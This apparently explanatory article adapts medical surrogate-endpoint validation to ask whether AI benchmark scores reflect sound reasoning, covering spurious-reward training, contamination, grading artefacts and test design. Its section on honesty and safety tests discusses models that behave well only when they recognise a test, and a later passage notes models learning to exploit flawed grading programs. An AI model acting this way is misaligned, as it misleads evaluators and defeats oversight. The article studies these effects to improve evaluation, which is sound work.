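Buyse and colleagues used 10 trials with 10,255 patients to relate relapse-free survival to overall survival in early colorectal cancer. The correlation between treatment effects on the two outcomes was 0.94. A new treatment has to cut the rate of relapse or death by at least 7% (a hazard ratio of 0.93 or lower) before doctors can expect it to lengthen life. Because a new trial measures that cut imprecisely, the whole confidence interval for the hazard ratio should lie below 0.93.

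Their results for advanced disease were less stable. Across another 10 trials, the correlation was 0.99, but one trial of 150 patients had an unusually large benefit on both endpoints. Without that trial, the correlation fell to 0.74 (confidence interval 0.44 to 1.04) and the required reduction in progression rose from 14% to 23%. They found no fault in the trial that would justify excluding it. They suggested that it may be desirable to validate a surrogate on trials of several treatments that differ in effectiveness, to show that the relationship between the two effects does not depend on the treatment.

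*Validity of surrogate endpoints in oncology* (2011), a report by Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care (IQWiG), proposes numerical cut-offs for the correlation between treatment effects on the surrogate and on the outcome it stands in for. It treats a surrogate as valid if, in a highly reliable study, the lower end of the correlation's confidence interval is at least 0.85 ($R^2$ of about 0.72), and as invalid if the correlation is 0.7 or lower ($R^2$ of about 0.49). Between the cut-offs, validity is unclear, but a treatment can still count as beneficial if its effect on the surrogate exceeds the surrogate threshold effect.

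IQWiG also grades the reliability of the studies. It found high correlations for relapse-free survival in early colon cancer but judged the studies too unreliable to prove the surrogate valid, partly because it was unclear how the trials had been chosen. It acknowledges that no cut-off is generally accepted. *Evaluation of surrogate validation approaches accepted in German health technology assessment* (Buch and Schönstein, 2025) reports that IQWiG is still the only health technology assessment body in Europe to set numerical thresholds.

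Few collections of trials are large enough to pass. Gillhaus, Goertz and colleagues (2017), in *Surrogatvalidierung durch Korrelation und Surrogate Threshold Effect*, calculated that with 10 trials the observed correlation would have to be at least 0.964. The number of trials needed for an 80% chance of passing, when the true correlation is $\rho$, is approximately

$$n \approx 3 + \left(\frac{1.96+0.84}{\operatorname{artanh}\rho - \operatorname{artanh}0.85}\right)^2.$$

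For $\rho = 0.95$ this gives 27 trials, close to the 25 that Gillhaus and colleagues found by simulation. For $\rho = 0.9$ it gives about 170. An outright fail is also unlikely with little data. With five trials and no correlation, the confidence interval would extend above 0.7 about 77% of the time, and the verdict would then be "unclear".

The threshold-effect route is easier but still demanding. Buch and Schönstein simulated five trials of 1,000 patients each, with a treatment that cut both progression and death by 30%, and found only about a 40% chance of success. They work for the drug company Boehringer Ingelheim, and some of the researchers who ran the earlier simulation worked for Pfizer. Drug companies would benefit from a less demanding standard, but anyone can check the calculations.

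### Noise in both measurements

Imprecise measurements make a good surrogate look worse. Schultzberg gives the example of a company with a log of past changes to a customer-support system. The true effects on the test score have a variance of 4, and measurement error adds 1, so 4/5 of the observed variance is real. For the effect on users, the true variance is 0.09 and error adds another 0.09, so half is real. If the true $R^2$ is 0.6, the company will observe about

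$$0.8 \times 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.24.$$

A company that knows how large its measurement errors are can subtract their variances before calculating $R^2$. In simulations with 200 interventions, a true $R^2$ of 0.5 and as much noise as signal, the uncorrected estimate was too low by 0.37 on average, while the corrected one was too high by 0.03. Individual corrected estimates were still typically off by about 0.17.

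The correction assumes that errors in the two measurements are independent, which they will not be if the company calculates both from the same user sessions. With a correlation of 0.3 between the errors, a true $R^2$ of 0.60 appeared as 0.86 even after correction, and with a correlation of 0.5 it appeared as 0.98. The small ovarian cancer centres had the same problem, and it would affect any study that used one set of answers to measure both a model's score and its soundness.

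Schultzberg also applied the method to real data from Upworthy, a website that randomly showed readers different headlines for the same article. An AI judge rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and the true endpoint was how often readers clicked. Across 183 headline changes, the corrected $R^2$ was only 0.023. Measurement error doesn't explain this low value, since 93% of the variance in the judge's effects and 74% of the variance in clicks was real. Under the rule, the company could have adopted a new headline without a live test only if its rating rose by 134 points, which is impossible on a 100-point scale.

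The result is not surprising, because a clear headline can give readers less reason to click. It shows that a precise measurement can be useless as a surrogate and that the method can detect this, but it is not evidence about whether benchmark scores predict sound reasoning.

### Checking after the score takes over

Once a company starts relying on a score it has validated, it stops collecting the evidence that justified doing so. Under Schultzberg's rule, the company releases changes with large gains in score, drops those with large losses, and runs live tests only on the rest. If changes with large gains later stop helping users, the live tests may show almost no sign of it, because they don't include those changes.

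Schultzberg simulated such a break. The company had accepted a 10% risk that a released change would not help users, but after the break, 31% of released changes did not help. Monitoring the remaining live tests detected the problem in only 1.7% of runs. When the company also ran live tests on a random 40% of the changes it was releasing, it detected the problem in 96% of runs. The selection has to be random so that the tested changes represent all the released ones.

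A developer who used a benchmark to judge reasoning would need the same safeguard. Even after validating the benchmark, researchers would have to keep examining the internal processes of a random sample of the models that passed on score alone.

### Why comparing different models does not answer the question

Researchers often report that models that do well on one benchmark also do well on another. Such a correlation relates two surrogates without measuring the true endpoint, sound internal reasoning. For example, if both tests use multiple-choice questions, a trick for eliminating implausible options would raise both scores.

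Measuring how soundly many published models reason would fix that problem but leave another. Schultzberg describes two groups of interventions in which the effects on score and outcome are unrelated within each group. The effects have a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, but they average −3 on both measures in one group and +3 in the other. Pooling the groups gives an $R^2$ of 0.81. Similarly, large new models might score higher and reason more soundly than small old ones, even if raising a given model's score did not improve its reasoning.

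Models also differ from one another in many ways at once. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026) point out in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* that newer models need much less computation to reach a given benchmark score. This could be because their designs are better, or because developers have increasingly tuned training data to resemble benchmark tasks. Both factors are related to release date, so it is hard to separate them by comparing published models.

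*Informed decision‐making* (Weir and Taylor, 2022) describes a three-level hierarchy of evidence for surrogate outcomes in medicine. The lowest level is biological plausibility, the middle is an observed association between the surrogate and the outcome, and the highest is randomised evidence that treatments which improve the surrogate also improve the outcome. A correlation between two benchmarks does not reach even the middle level, because neither benchmark is the outcome.

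### The missing study

No known collection pairs changes in score with changes in the soundness of internal processes across many interventions. There are individual cases, such as the network trained on interchange swaps and the one that learned clock arithmetic. In both, the mechanism changed but the score in question did not.

Other researchers have built parts of what such a study needs. *Circuit Distillation* (2025) reports the accuracy of base and fine-tuned models and the share of it that their circuits retain, between 89% and 97%. But a circuit for striking out digits could retain all of a model's accuracy, so this share does not measure soundness. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry* (2025) examines how strongly and variously a model's internal parts are active after training, which does not measure soundness either.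 *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) compares models before and after distillation, knowledge editing and unlearning, but only through their responses to sets of prompts. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, comes closest to providing the tools for such a study. It finds circuits, uses them to prune, compress or fine-tune a model, and scores each resulting version on standard benchmarks.

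A full study would sample the kinds of change that developers actually make.

| Intervention | Versions to compare |
|---|---|
| Training data | the same training run with and without a set of worked solutions |
| Fine-tuning | a model before and after training on varied problems, or on near-copies of the test items |
| Reinforcement learning | a model before and after training that rewards right answers, or that also rewards valid steps |
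| Distillation | a small model before and after training on a larger model's answers, or on its written reasoning |
| Prompting | the same model asked for a bare answer or for its steps |

The sample should include interventions likely to improve, preserve and harm sound reasoning. The colorectal trials showed how unstable a correlation can be when only one case has a large effect. But researchers could produce almost any $R^2$ by choosing enough extreme cases, so the mix has to resemble the changes that developers would later use the score to evaluate.

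For each intervention, the researchers would proceed as follows:

1. Choose a task, such as comparing lengths in different units, for which they can state the sound methods and the likely heuristics.
2. Make the change to one copy of a model and leave another copy unchanged, repeating the training several times to average out luck.
3. Measure the change in S as the difference between the two versions' benchmark scores.
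4. Measure the change in T on a separate set of problems that covers the whole stated range. Interchange interventions would test whether each answer came from any of the sound methods, since training may move a model from one sound method to another.
5. Check on networks with a known method that the instrument makes the same errors before and after the change, and correct for those errors.
6. Regress the changes in T on the changes in S, and calculate the intervention-level $R^2$ and the surrogate threshold effect.

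Using separate problems in steps 3 and 4 keeps chance errors in the two measurements from being correlated. To calculate the item-level $R^2$ as well, the researchers would need to measure both S and T on some of the same answers.

The number of interventions needed depends on the standard of proof. By IQWiG's cut-off, 27 would probably be enough if the true correlation were 0.95 and the researchers measured every effect perfectly, but their measurements would contain errors. Suppose the true changes in score and in soundness both have a standard deviation of 10 points, and the researchers test 1,000 answers from each changed model for S and another 1,000 for T. If their instrument correctly classifies 80% of sound processes and 80% of unsound ones, the observed correlation would be about 0.91 and they would need about 120 interventions. With only 100 answers per model for T, the observed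 correlation would be about 0.72, and they could not expect to meet the cut-off without correcting for noise.

Even 120 may be too few. Ge and colleagues simulated collections of 10 to 30 trials with a yes-or-no surrogate and found that when the true trial-level $R^2$ was 0.95, the usual estimate was too low by 0.25 on average. IQWiG warns that a surrogate validated for one kind of treatment may not be valid for another, and Schultzberg advises against pooling different kinds of intervention. Researchers who followed that advice would need separate collections for distillation and reinforcement learning. With five collections of 120, they would have to judge the process behind 600,000 answers, plus those from the unchanged models.

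Experts reading answers one by one could not do that, but interchange tests run automatically once researchers have located the relevant variables. A first study could therefore use small open models and simple tasks, and start with prompting, which requires no retraining. König and colleagues caution that results from small models sometimes don't hold for large ones, and that only experiments on the large models can show whether they do. Before anyone applied the result to a frontier model, its developer would have to repeat at least some of the comparisons on that model.

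## How a score can rise while reasoning gets worse

A record of many retrainings might show that some raised a model's score but made its reasoning worse, which would be a case of the surrogate paradox. *Criteria for surrogate end points* (Chen, Geng and Jia, 2007), which named the paradox, also required that a better surrogate improve the true endpoint. Read strictly, that definition cannot apply to a benchmark, because getting an answer right doesn't affect the reasoning that produced it. A looser version, which also covers the arrhythmia trial, requires only that good scores and sound reasoning usually occur together.

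### Three sources of the paradox

*Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* (Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) summarises three situations in which the surrogate paradox can occur, as set out by the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele.

A medical treatment can harm patients by a path that bypasses the surrogate measure. A benchmark score comes after the reasoning, so the danger is that training raises the score by a path that bypasses the reasoning. Training on near-copies of test items can do this, and even a modest effect may be enough. In the invented example, the success rate of unsound processes had to rise only from 20% to 34% to offset the loss of sound reasoning in the score, and it rose to 80%.

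The surrogate and the outcome may also be correlated because something else affects both, as a damaged heart may cause both extra beats and sudden death. Similarly, a language model that processed more mathematical text in pretraining, the first stage of its training, may have learned better methods and also memorised more published test problems. Scores would then correlate with sound reasoning across models, but training that improved only a model's recall would raise its score without improving its methods. A common cause explains why an intervention fails to bring the expected benefit, but the outcome gets worse only if the intervention also does some harm.

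Finally, the treatment may improve the surrogate in some patients while the outcome depends on the surrogate in others. Yin, Liu and colleagues (2016) describe an example that Chen, Geng and Jia invented, in *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities*. The example has two kinds of patient, and the drug affects the outcome only through the surrogate. The effects are in percentage points.

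| | 70% of patients | 30% of patients | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug's effect on the chance of a good surrogate reading | +97 | −19 | +62.2 |
| Effect of a good reading on the chance of a good outcome | +1 | +98 | +30.1 |
| Drug's effect on the chance of a good outcome | +1.0 | −18.6 | −4.9 |

Both averages in the first two rows are positive, but the drug mostly improves the reading in people for whom it hardly matters.

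Suppose a model reasons soundly on all 100 problems in a benchmark, 70 routine and 30 unusual, but miscopies its answer on 20 of the routine ones. It scores 80. Further training stops the miscopying but also replaces the sound method with a heuristic on 10 of the unusual problems. The score rises to at least 90, even if the heuristic gets all 10 wrong, while the number of problems the model handles soundly falls from 100 to 90.

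This is easier to detect in a model than in patients. Wolfson and Henn (2014), in *Hard, harder, hardest*, explain that each person in a trial receives either the treatment or the control, so investigators never see the other result. A developer can run both versions of a model on the same problem, several times if the answers vary. *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (2017) defines a version of the paradox in which the treatment harms more people on the outcome than on the surrogate. Medical researchers can usually only put bounds on those counts, but a developer with a reliable way to judge reasoning processes could make them directly.

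### Conditions that rule it out

*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists three conditions that together exclude the paradox. For right and wrong answers, they amount to the following.

| Condition | What a developer needs to check it |
|---|---|
| Right answers come from sound processes more often than wrong answers do | judgements of the processes behind both kinds of answer |
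| The trained model gets at least as many answers right | the two scores |
| A right answer is at least as likely to be sound after training as before, and so is a wrong one | judgements of the processes in both versions |

A short calculation shows why they are enough. Write $P_0$ for the original model and $P_1$ for the trained one. Then

$$P_1(\text{sound}) = \sum_s P_1(\text{sound}\mid s)\,P_1(s) \;\geq\; \sum_s P_0(\text{sound}\mid s)\,P_1(s) \;\geq\; \sum_s P_0(\text{sound}\mid s)\,P_0(s) = P_0(\text{sound}),$$

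where $s$ is either right or wrong. The left-hand inequality holds because each kind of answer is at least as likely to be sound as it was. The right-hand one holds because the trained model gives more right answers, and those are the ones more often sound.

The condition in the table's last row is a one-sided form of capture, and it suits benchmarks better. Both invented trained models failed capture, but only the near-copy model, whose right answers were less often sound than the base model's, fails this condition.

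A developer who has judged the reasoning processes in both versions of a model already knows whether reasoning improved, so the conditions are useful mainly if they carry over to later models. *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (2025) warns that the conditions protect a new study from the paradox only if the relations between surrogate and outcome stay the same, which is unlikely. The conditions are also sufficient but not necessary, so a model that fails one may still reason better than before.

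Yin and colleagues offer a test that needs less data about the new treatment, for cases where the treatment affects the outcome only through the surrogate. The test rules out the paradox if the surrogate's average effect on the outcome exceeds a threshold that investigators can calculate. In the example above, the threshold is 37.2 points and the effect is 30.1, so the test correctly does not rule out the paradox. The test cannot be used for benchmarks, because a score has no effect on the reasoning behind it.

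VanderWeele concluded that evidence from many trials was the best guide to the risk. Shafie Khorassani and colleagues describe how to use that evidence to estimate how often a new treatment would improve the surrogate but harm the outcome. This can be common even when the two effects are highly correlated. Suppose training methods raise scores by 10 points on average and soundness by 2, both changes have a standard deviation of 10, and the correlation between them is 0.9. If both follow bell curves, about 26% of methods would raise the score and reduce soundness.

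### Random rewards

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that rewards containing no information about mathematics could raise a model's mathematics score. The study used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model normally attempts each problem several times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The researchers replaced the program's check with less informative signals, including a coin toss. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which started at 49.4% on the benchmark MATH-500, improved with all of them.

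| What the training rewarded | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| correct answers | 29.1 |
| the model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| a particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| attempts chosen by coin toss | 21.4 |
| any answer inside a box | 13.8 |

Llama and OLMo models mostly gained little from the uninformative rewards or got worse. On AIME 2025, a contest written after the models' training data cutoff, these rewards changed the Qwen model's score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

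Shao and colleagues suggested that training strengthens habits the model already has. One such habit is writing Python code while solving a problem, without running it. The Qwen model did this on 65% of problems at first and on over 90% after training. Its accuracy was 60.9% with code and 28.0% without. If those accuracies had stayed the same, using code on every problem would have raised the score by only 11.5 points, so writing code more often can't account for the whole gain from random rewards. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that uninformative rewards also helped a Llama model on two kinds of task, although it almost never wrote code.

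The proposed mechanism is a cap on how far one training step can raise the probability of a word. A 20% cap stops a word with a probability of 0.5 from rising above 0.6, but it never restrains a word at 0.85, because the limit would be 1.02 and a probability can't exceed 1. Random rewards might therefore favour whatever the model already tends to write. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that this bias is too weak for a model to learn anything from it alone. They also obtained gains with Llama and QwQ models, and proposed that random rewards do less damage to a strong model because it makes fewer wrong attempts for them to reinforce.

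In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) blamed contamination, meaning that test problems had leaked into the training data. They showed models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time and gave the right answer to 53.6% of the truncated problems. For Llama3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a newer test, LiveMathBench, the Qwen model completed none of the problems. When they trained the Qwen model on freshly generated arithmetic, only correct rewards produced steady gains.

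Contamination is strong evidence against reading the MATH-500 gains as better reasoning, but it can't explain every gain from random rewards. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested saved versions of OLMo-2 on synthetic problems, which it could not have memorised. They trained two versions on identical attempts with identical random rewards. The later version gained 4.5 or 13.7 points on average, depending on which version had written the attempts, and the earlier one gained 0.6 or 2.9. Since both learned from the same attempts, the number of wrong attempts cannot explain the difference in their gains.

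Individual runs varied widely. The later version started at 13.5%, and its best run reached 80%. In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random text but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem. The best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run exceeded 23%.

Training with random rewards may improve a model's reasoning, even though the rewards carry no information about which answers are right. The model may already have a sound method that it seldom uses, and training may make it use that method more often. Mao and colleagues measured accuracy, not internal processes, so their results do not show whether this happened. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, treats the cause of the gains as an open question.

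### The same answers in a different place

Some training raises a score by changing only how a model presents its answers. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) compared base models with versions trained on mathematics, using multiple-choice tests on other subjects. Asked about a runner's speed, one base model wrote that the correct answer was "B) 5 m/s", and its trained successor put the letter B in a box. Both answers were right. Many scoring programs look for the answer inside a box, and one that reads only boxes would mark only the trained model correct.

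Lyu scored the same outputs again with a program that accepts either form. Across four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, the average gain shrank from 22.5 points to 4.0, so 82% of the original gain came from format. When separate language models read the responses instead, the share was 77%. A 32-billion-parameter pair trained by another method showed almost no format effect. Lyu chose the combinations of scoring program and test, so the 82% does not apply directly to the gains developers have published.

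A gain of this kind breaks measurement invariance but does not harm the reasoning. Sound reasoning becomes more likely to earn a mark because the grading program stops missing correct answers. Before training, the score understated what the model could do.

### How much evidence there is of worse reasoning

To show that a higher score came with worse reasoning, researchers would have to find problems that the model used to solve soundly and now solves unsoundly. Among the studies of random rewards, *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to showing this, because it examines the internals of the Qwen model.

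Yan and colleagues focused on MATH-500 problems that a model got right only after training with uninformative rewards. Restoring the original neuron weights in layers 18 to 20 cut accuracy on a set of these problems from 98% to 86%. The original model scored 78% on the set, so restoring the weights removed 12 of the 20 points gained. The same change left accuracy on LiveMathBench problems at 70%. They conclude that the training strengthened a route for retrieving memorised answers.

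A more selective experiment gives a smaller estimate of how many new correct answers came from memory. Researchers used a probe to flag problems that the model seemed to be answering from memory, and weakened 50 neurons only on those problems. Of 128 answers that were right only after training, 19 (15%) became wrong. Scores on three of four newer benchmarks did not change, and the fourth fell by a point. The other 109 answers may depend on memory in ways the experiment missed, or may reflect better formatting. Yan and colleagues counted every newly correct answer on a contaminated test as leaked, so their count would include answers gained through better formatting as well as those gained through memory.

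When a model recalls the answer to a problem it previously got wrong, its score rises without sound reasoning behind the new answer, but recall hasn't replaced sound reasoning. On problems the model got right both before and after training, restoring the old weights made almost no difference, so there is no sign that it had switched to recall on those problems. The clearest sign of damage is that training lowered the probability the model assigned to the text of problems and solutions as a whole, while raising the probability of the memorised answers. This suggests that the model got worse at modelling language, but it doesn't measure reasoning. The random-reward experiments are therefore good evidence that a score can rise without a matching gain in reasoning, but only weak, indirect evidence that reasoning can get worse at the same time.

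### Selecting and training on a score

A score is weaker evidence once a developer has used it to choose between models. Suppose a developer tries 100 variations on a training method. Each changes the score partly by changing the reasoning and partly by changing shortcuts, and these two effects are independent, each with a standard deviation of 2 points. The total change then has a standard deviation of 2.8 points, and the best of the 100 will gain about 7.1 points on average, with only half of that coming from reasoning. If shortcuts occasionally produce very large gains, they will account for even more of the winner's lead.

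Training on right answers can do more than select shortcuts that already exist. Consider a model that uses a sound method 80% of the time and recalls an answer the other 20%. The sound method gives the right answer 90% of the time, because of slips, and recall always works on the training problems. In a simplified version of the update that Chen and colleagues analyse, each step multiplies the probability of a method by $e^{\eta r}$, where $r$ is its average reward and $\eta$ is the step size, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. After $n$ steps,

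$$\frac{P_n(\text{recall})}{P_n(\text{sound})} = \frac{0.2}{0.8}\,e^{\eta n(1-0.9)}.$$

After 200 steps with $\eta = 0.1$, the share of answers from the sound method falls from 80% to 35%, while the score rises from 92% to 96%. Every reward is accurate, but training reduces the sound method's share because that method is slightly less reliable on these problems. The developer would discover this only by testing the model on problems whose answers it could not recall.

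Stronger models may find more of these opportunities. *Checking the Checkers* notes that a model can exploit an error in its grading program only if some of its answers trigger the error. In one study it covers, Llama-3.1-8B did not learn to exploit a flawed grading program even after researchers primed it to do so, but Qwen models of similar size did. A benchmark that worked well on one generation of models may therefore need to be validated again for the next.

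### Tests of honesty and safety

Recognising a test of honesty or safety can be enough for a model to pass it, because the right response is usually to behave well. A model that recognises a mathematics test still has to work out the answers, unless it has memorised them. A model that represents internally that it is being tested may behave well for that reason, in which case its score is weak evidence of how it behaves at other times.

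Suppose a model recognises a share $a$ of the scenarios as tests. It behaves well in a share $g$ of those and in a share $b$ of the rest. Its score is

$$\text{score} = a\,g + (1-a)\,b.$$

Suppose a model recognises half the scenarios as tests, always behaves well in those, and behaves well in 90% of the others. It scores 95%. Its successor recognises 90% of the scenarios, also always behaves well in those, and behaves well in only 80% of the others. It scores 98%. The score has risen by 3 points, while the rate of bad behaviour in scenarios the model does not recognise as tests has doubled from 10% to 20%. General ability could be a common cause, since a more capable model may be better both at following its instructions and at recognising tests.

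Researchers can look for this effect with the kind of intervention they use to study circuits. They find activations that distinguish tests from ordinary use, suppress them, and run the safety test again. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 described a similar experiment, in which suppressing such activations made some kinds of misbehaviour more common.

If the score falls when researchers suppress the model's representation of being tested, that suggests some of the good behaviour depended on recognising the test. To rule out general damage to the model, researchers must also suppress unrelated activations by the same amount and check that the score holds. If the score does not fall, the model may behave well whether or not it recognises a test, or the researchers may have missed part of the representation. Training on the safety score makes the problem harder, because a model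 that behaves well only when it recognises a test earns the same reward on those tests as one that always behaves well.

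## Test designs that tell sound reasoning from shortcuts

Most people who test a model cannot suppress its activations, but they can choose which problems to give it. A score is evidence of how the model reached its answers only if a rival process would have earned a different score. It is more useful to ask how strongly a result favours one process over another than to apply the strict version of this principle in *The Evaluation Trap* (2026), under which a benchmark fails if a system without the mechanism in question can satisfy it. Taken literally, that version would fail every benchmark, because a table of stored answers can pass any finite test.

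### The likelihood ratio

The earlier odds formula for a single answer extends to a whole test. If $D$ is all of a model's answers, then

$$\frac{P(\text{sound} \mid D)}{P(\text{shortcut} \mid D)} = \frac{P(\text{sound})}{P(\text{shortcut})} \times \frac{P(D \mid \text{sound})}{P(D \mid \text{shortcut})}.$$

The last factor is again the likelihood ratio, here between sound reasoning and a particular shortcut. On the teacher's four fractions, striking out digits and dividing by the common factor both give four right answers. The ratio is therefore 1, so a perfect score doesn't change the odds, and neither would a perfect score on a hundred more fractions for which both methods give the right answer.

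Adding 12/24 to the test helps separate pupils who divide properly from those who strike out the shared digit, which gives 1/4 instead of 1/2. Suppose pupils who divide properly get it right 95% of the time, and those who strike out digits get it right 5% of the time, perhaps because they reconsider. A right answer then multiplies the odds of sound reasoning by 0.95/0.05 = 19. An answer of 1/4 is even stronger evidence of striking out digits, because a slip in proper division would rarely produce exactly that value.

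The ratio always compares sound reasoning with a specific alternative. A pupil who strikes out digits but has memorized that 12 is half of 24 would pass all five items, and the teacher would need an item like 13/39 to detect the shortcut.

### Working out in advance what a test can separate

Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Local Accuracy*, devised an audit that shows, before anyone runs a model on a test, which rival methods the test can tell apart. Their problems give some facts and rules and ask whether a statement is true, false or unknown. A separate program works out the correct answer. Each problem has three versions: the original, one with an edit that changes the correct answer, and one with an edit that leaves it the same. The model replies with A, B or C, which can stand for the three labels in six orders. The researchers either take the letter the model writes or compare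 the probabilities it gives to the three letters. That makes 3 × 6 × 2 = 36 possible observations per problem.

They then defined seven policies, which are fixed rules for responding. The ideal policy always follows the logic. Of the six flawed ones, one keeps its original answer after every edit and another always changes it. The other four depend on particular letters or fail under one way of reading the answer.

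| What the tester observes | Observations per problem | Groups of policies the tester can tell apart | Flawed policies that look ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| the original version | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| also the edit that changes the answer | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| also the edit that does not | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| also both ways of reading the answer | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| also all six letter orders | 36 | 7 | 0 |

All seven policies give the same answer to the original version, so every likelihood ratio is 1 and more problems of that kind would not help distinguish them. But a tester doesn't need all 36 observations, because Luo and colleagues found 26 pairs that each separate the ideal policy from the other six. Each pair consists of a written answer to the version whose correct answer changed and the letter probabilities for the version whose correct answer stayed the same.

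These numbers depend on which policies the researchers included. They chose seven that all answer the original problem correctly, and an eighth might take more observations to expose. Test designers can apply the same procedure more generally by listing the shortcuts a model might use, working out how each would score, and adding items until the scores differ.

Luo and colleagues also tested two small models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 48 problems. The models got 62.0% of the originals right but passed a stricter test only 32.4% of the time. To pass, a model had to answer both the original and the changed version correctly and give the same answer after the harmless edit. Much of that gap comes from the added requirements, since a model that got 62% of each version right, with independent errors, would get both right only 38% of the time.

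In an earlier run on 24 problems, when the models had the original right, they kept their answer after a harmless edit 91.8% of the time. After an edit that changed the correct answer, they gave the new one only 16.8% of the time, about half the rate of random guessing. But the new answer was always "unknown", so a model that merely avoids that label would produce the same pattern.

### Items on which the cues conflict

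A tester can choose items on which a shortcut and the correct method give different answers, such as comparing 110 cm with 1.2 m. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied a question that spread on social media in February 2026. Someone wants to wash their car at a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. The short distance suggests walking, but they should drive because the car has to be there.

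A model that answers "drive" is not using the rule "walk when it's near". It may still be using another rule, such as always choosing the more cautious option, which would score 100% on a test made only of questions like this one. Li and colleagues therefore wrote 100 pairs of scenarios in which a small edit, such as changing a couch to a lamp, removes the hidden constraint and reverses the right answer. They measured

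$$\text{selectivity} = P(\text{cautious} \mid \text{constraint present}) - P(\text{cautious} \mid \text{constraint absent}).$$

A model that always chooses the cautious option gets a selectivity score of 1 − 1 = 0. Claude Opus 4.6 got every scenario with a constraint right, the best result of the ten models. It also chose the cautious option in 18% of the scenarios without a constraint, which put it fourth on selectivity. GPT-5.4 got 92% of the scenarios with a constraint right and chose the cautious option in 31% of those without one.

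The pairs can also reveal harm from an intervention that testing only constrained scenarios would miss. When Li and colleagues told DeepSeek R1 to imagine that the most obvious resource was unavailable, its accuracy on the constrained scenarios hardly changed, but its rate of wrong cautious choices rose by 31 percentage points.

Pairs do not show how a model combines the cue with the constraint, so Li and colleagues varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and measured, in log-odds, how strongly seven open models preferred walking. The preference for walking to the car wash fell with distance much as it did for a trip to a coffee shop, and the constraint only shifted the whole curve towards driving. If the constraint had determined the answer, distance would have made no difference. GPT-OSS-120B answered "drive" at every distance because it barely favours walking even to a coffee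 shop 10 metres away. Its preference there was +0.9, and the constraint's shift of about −2.5 brings it to −1.6. With the same shift, a model with a strong enough preference for walking would get the question wrong.

On items where a shortcut leads to the wrong answer, a model's errors help to identify the shortcut. In *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026), models predicted the result of running code while a cue suggested a different result, and wrong answers that matched the cue often outnumbered right ones. These tests give only behavioural evidence. According to *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026), diagnosing the mechanism requires patching the model's activations to see whether its internal signal for a constraint changes its decision.

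### Reworded and renumbered problems

If a model has memorised a problem's answer, changing the numbers should make it fail. GSM-Symbolic (2024) took 100 school mathematics problems and made 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. Most of the 25 models tested did worse on the new versions, and the researchers concluded that language models lacked genuine reasoning.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the test on 20 of those models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. They also found that the new versions contained larger numbers. Larger numbers make mistakes more likely even when a model uses the right method, so a drop in accuracy is weaker evidence of memorisation than it seems. When they accounted for number size, the change was no longer significant in four of the eight models.

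The remaining drops had different likely causes. For phi-2, the drop disappeared when the model wrote code and a computer did the arithmetic, which suggests that the model's plans were sound but its arithmetic was poor. For gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B, number size did not explain the drops, which disappeared when the researchers changed the format of the worked examples. Długosz and colleagues attribute these two drops to patterns learned from training data. With only 100 original problems, a modest drop is hard to detect, so the other twelve models cannot be said to have passed a test of reasoning.

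More recent models cope well with rewording. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) turned the same 100 problems into 4,473 tests using paraphrases, misspellings, new layouts, irrelevant text and other changes. The stronger models among the four tested, including o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, mostly kept their accuracy when only the surface of a problem changed. All four fell below 80% of their normal accuracy when the prompt included conflicting instructions, though that may reflect which instruction a model obeys more than how it reasons. Neither study covered the frontier models of late 2026.

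Golsefid's rewordings kept the original numbers and answers, so a model could pass by recognising a familiar problem and recalling its answer. Changing the numbers rules out recalled answers, but a model could still pass by using a procedure it had memorised for a particular story. That procedure would work for any numbers and fail only when the relations between the quantities changed.

Rewording can also alter a problem's difficulty. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy and Karmakar, 2026), GPT-4o paraphrased 100 multiple-choice exam questions. The average accuracy of six models fell from 61.5% to 56.4%, while GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 58.8% to 67.7%. With so few questions, this may be chance, but questions may also be easier for a model that phrased them itself.

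### Valid and flawed problems

A model that applies standard formulas without checking whether the situation is possible can answer every well-posed problem correctly. Problems with no valid answer can reveal that it skips this check. *Calculation and Rejection Diverge in Language Models Tested at Known Mechanical Limits* (Yang and Wang, 2026) uses problems about a loaded steel beam and a spinning disk. Above a certain load the beam collapses, and above a certain speed the disk bursts, so some questions about their later state have no answer. The researchers set the loads and speeds at known percentages above or below these limits and let models reply that they could not solve the problem. The table shows results for three of the twelve models, each tested on 38 valid and 38 flawed problems.

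| Model | Valid problems solved | Valid problems wrongly rejected | Flawed problems rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 38 | 0 | 38 |
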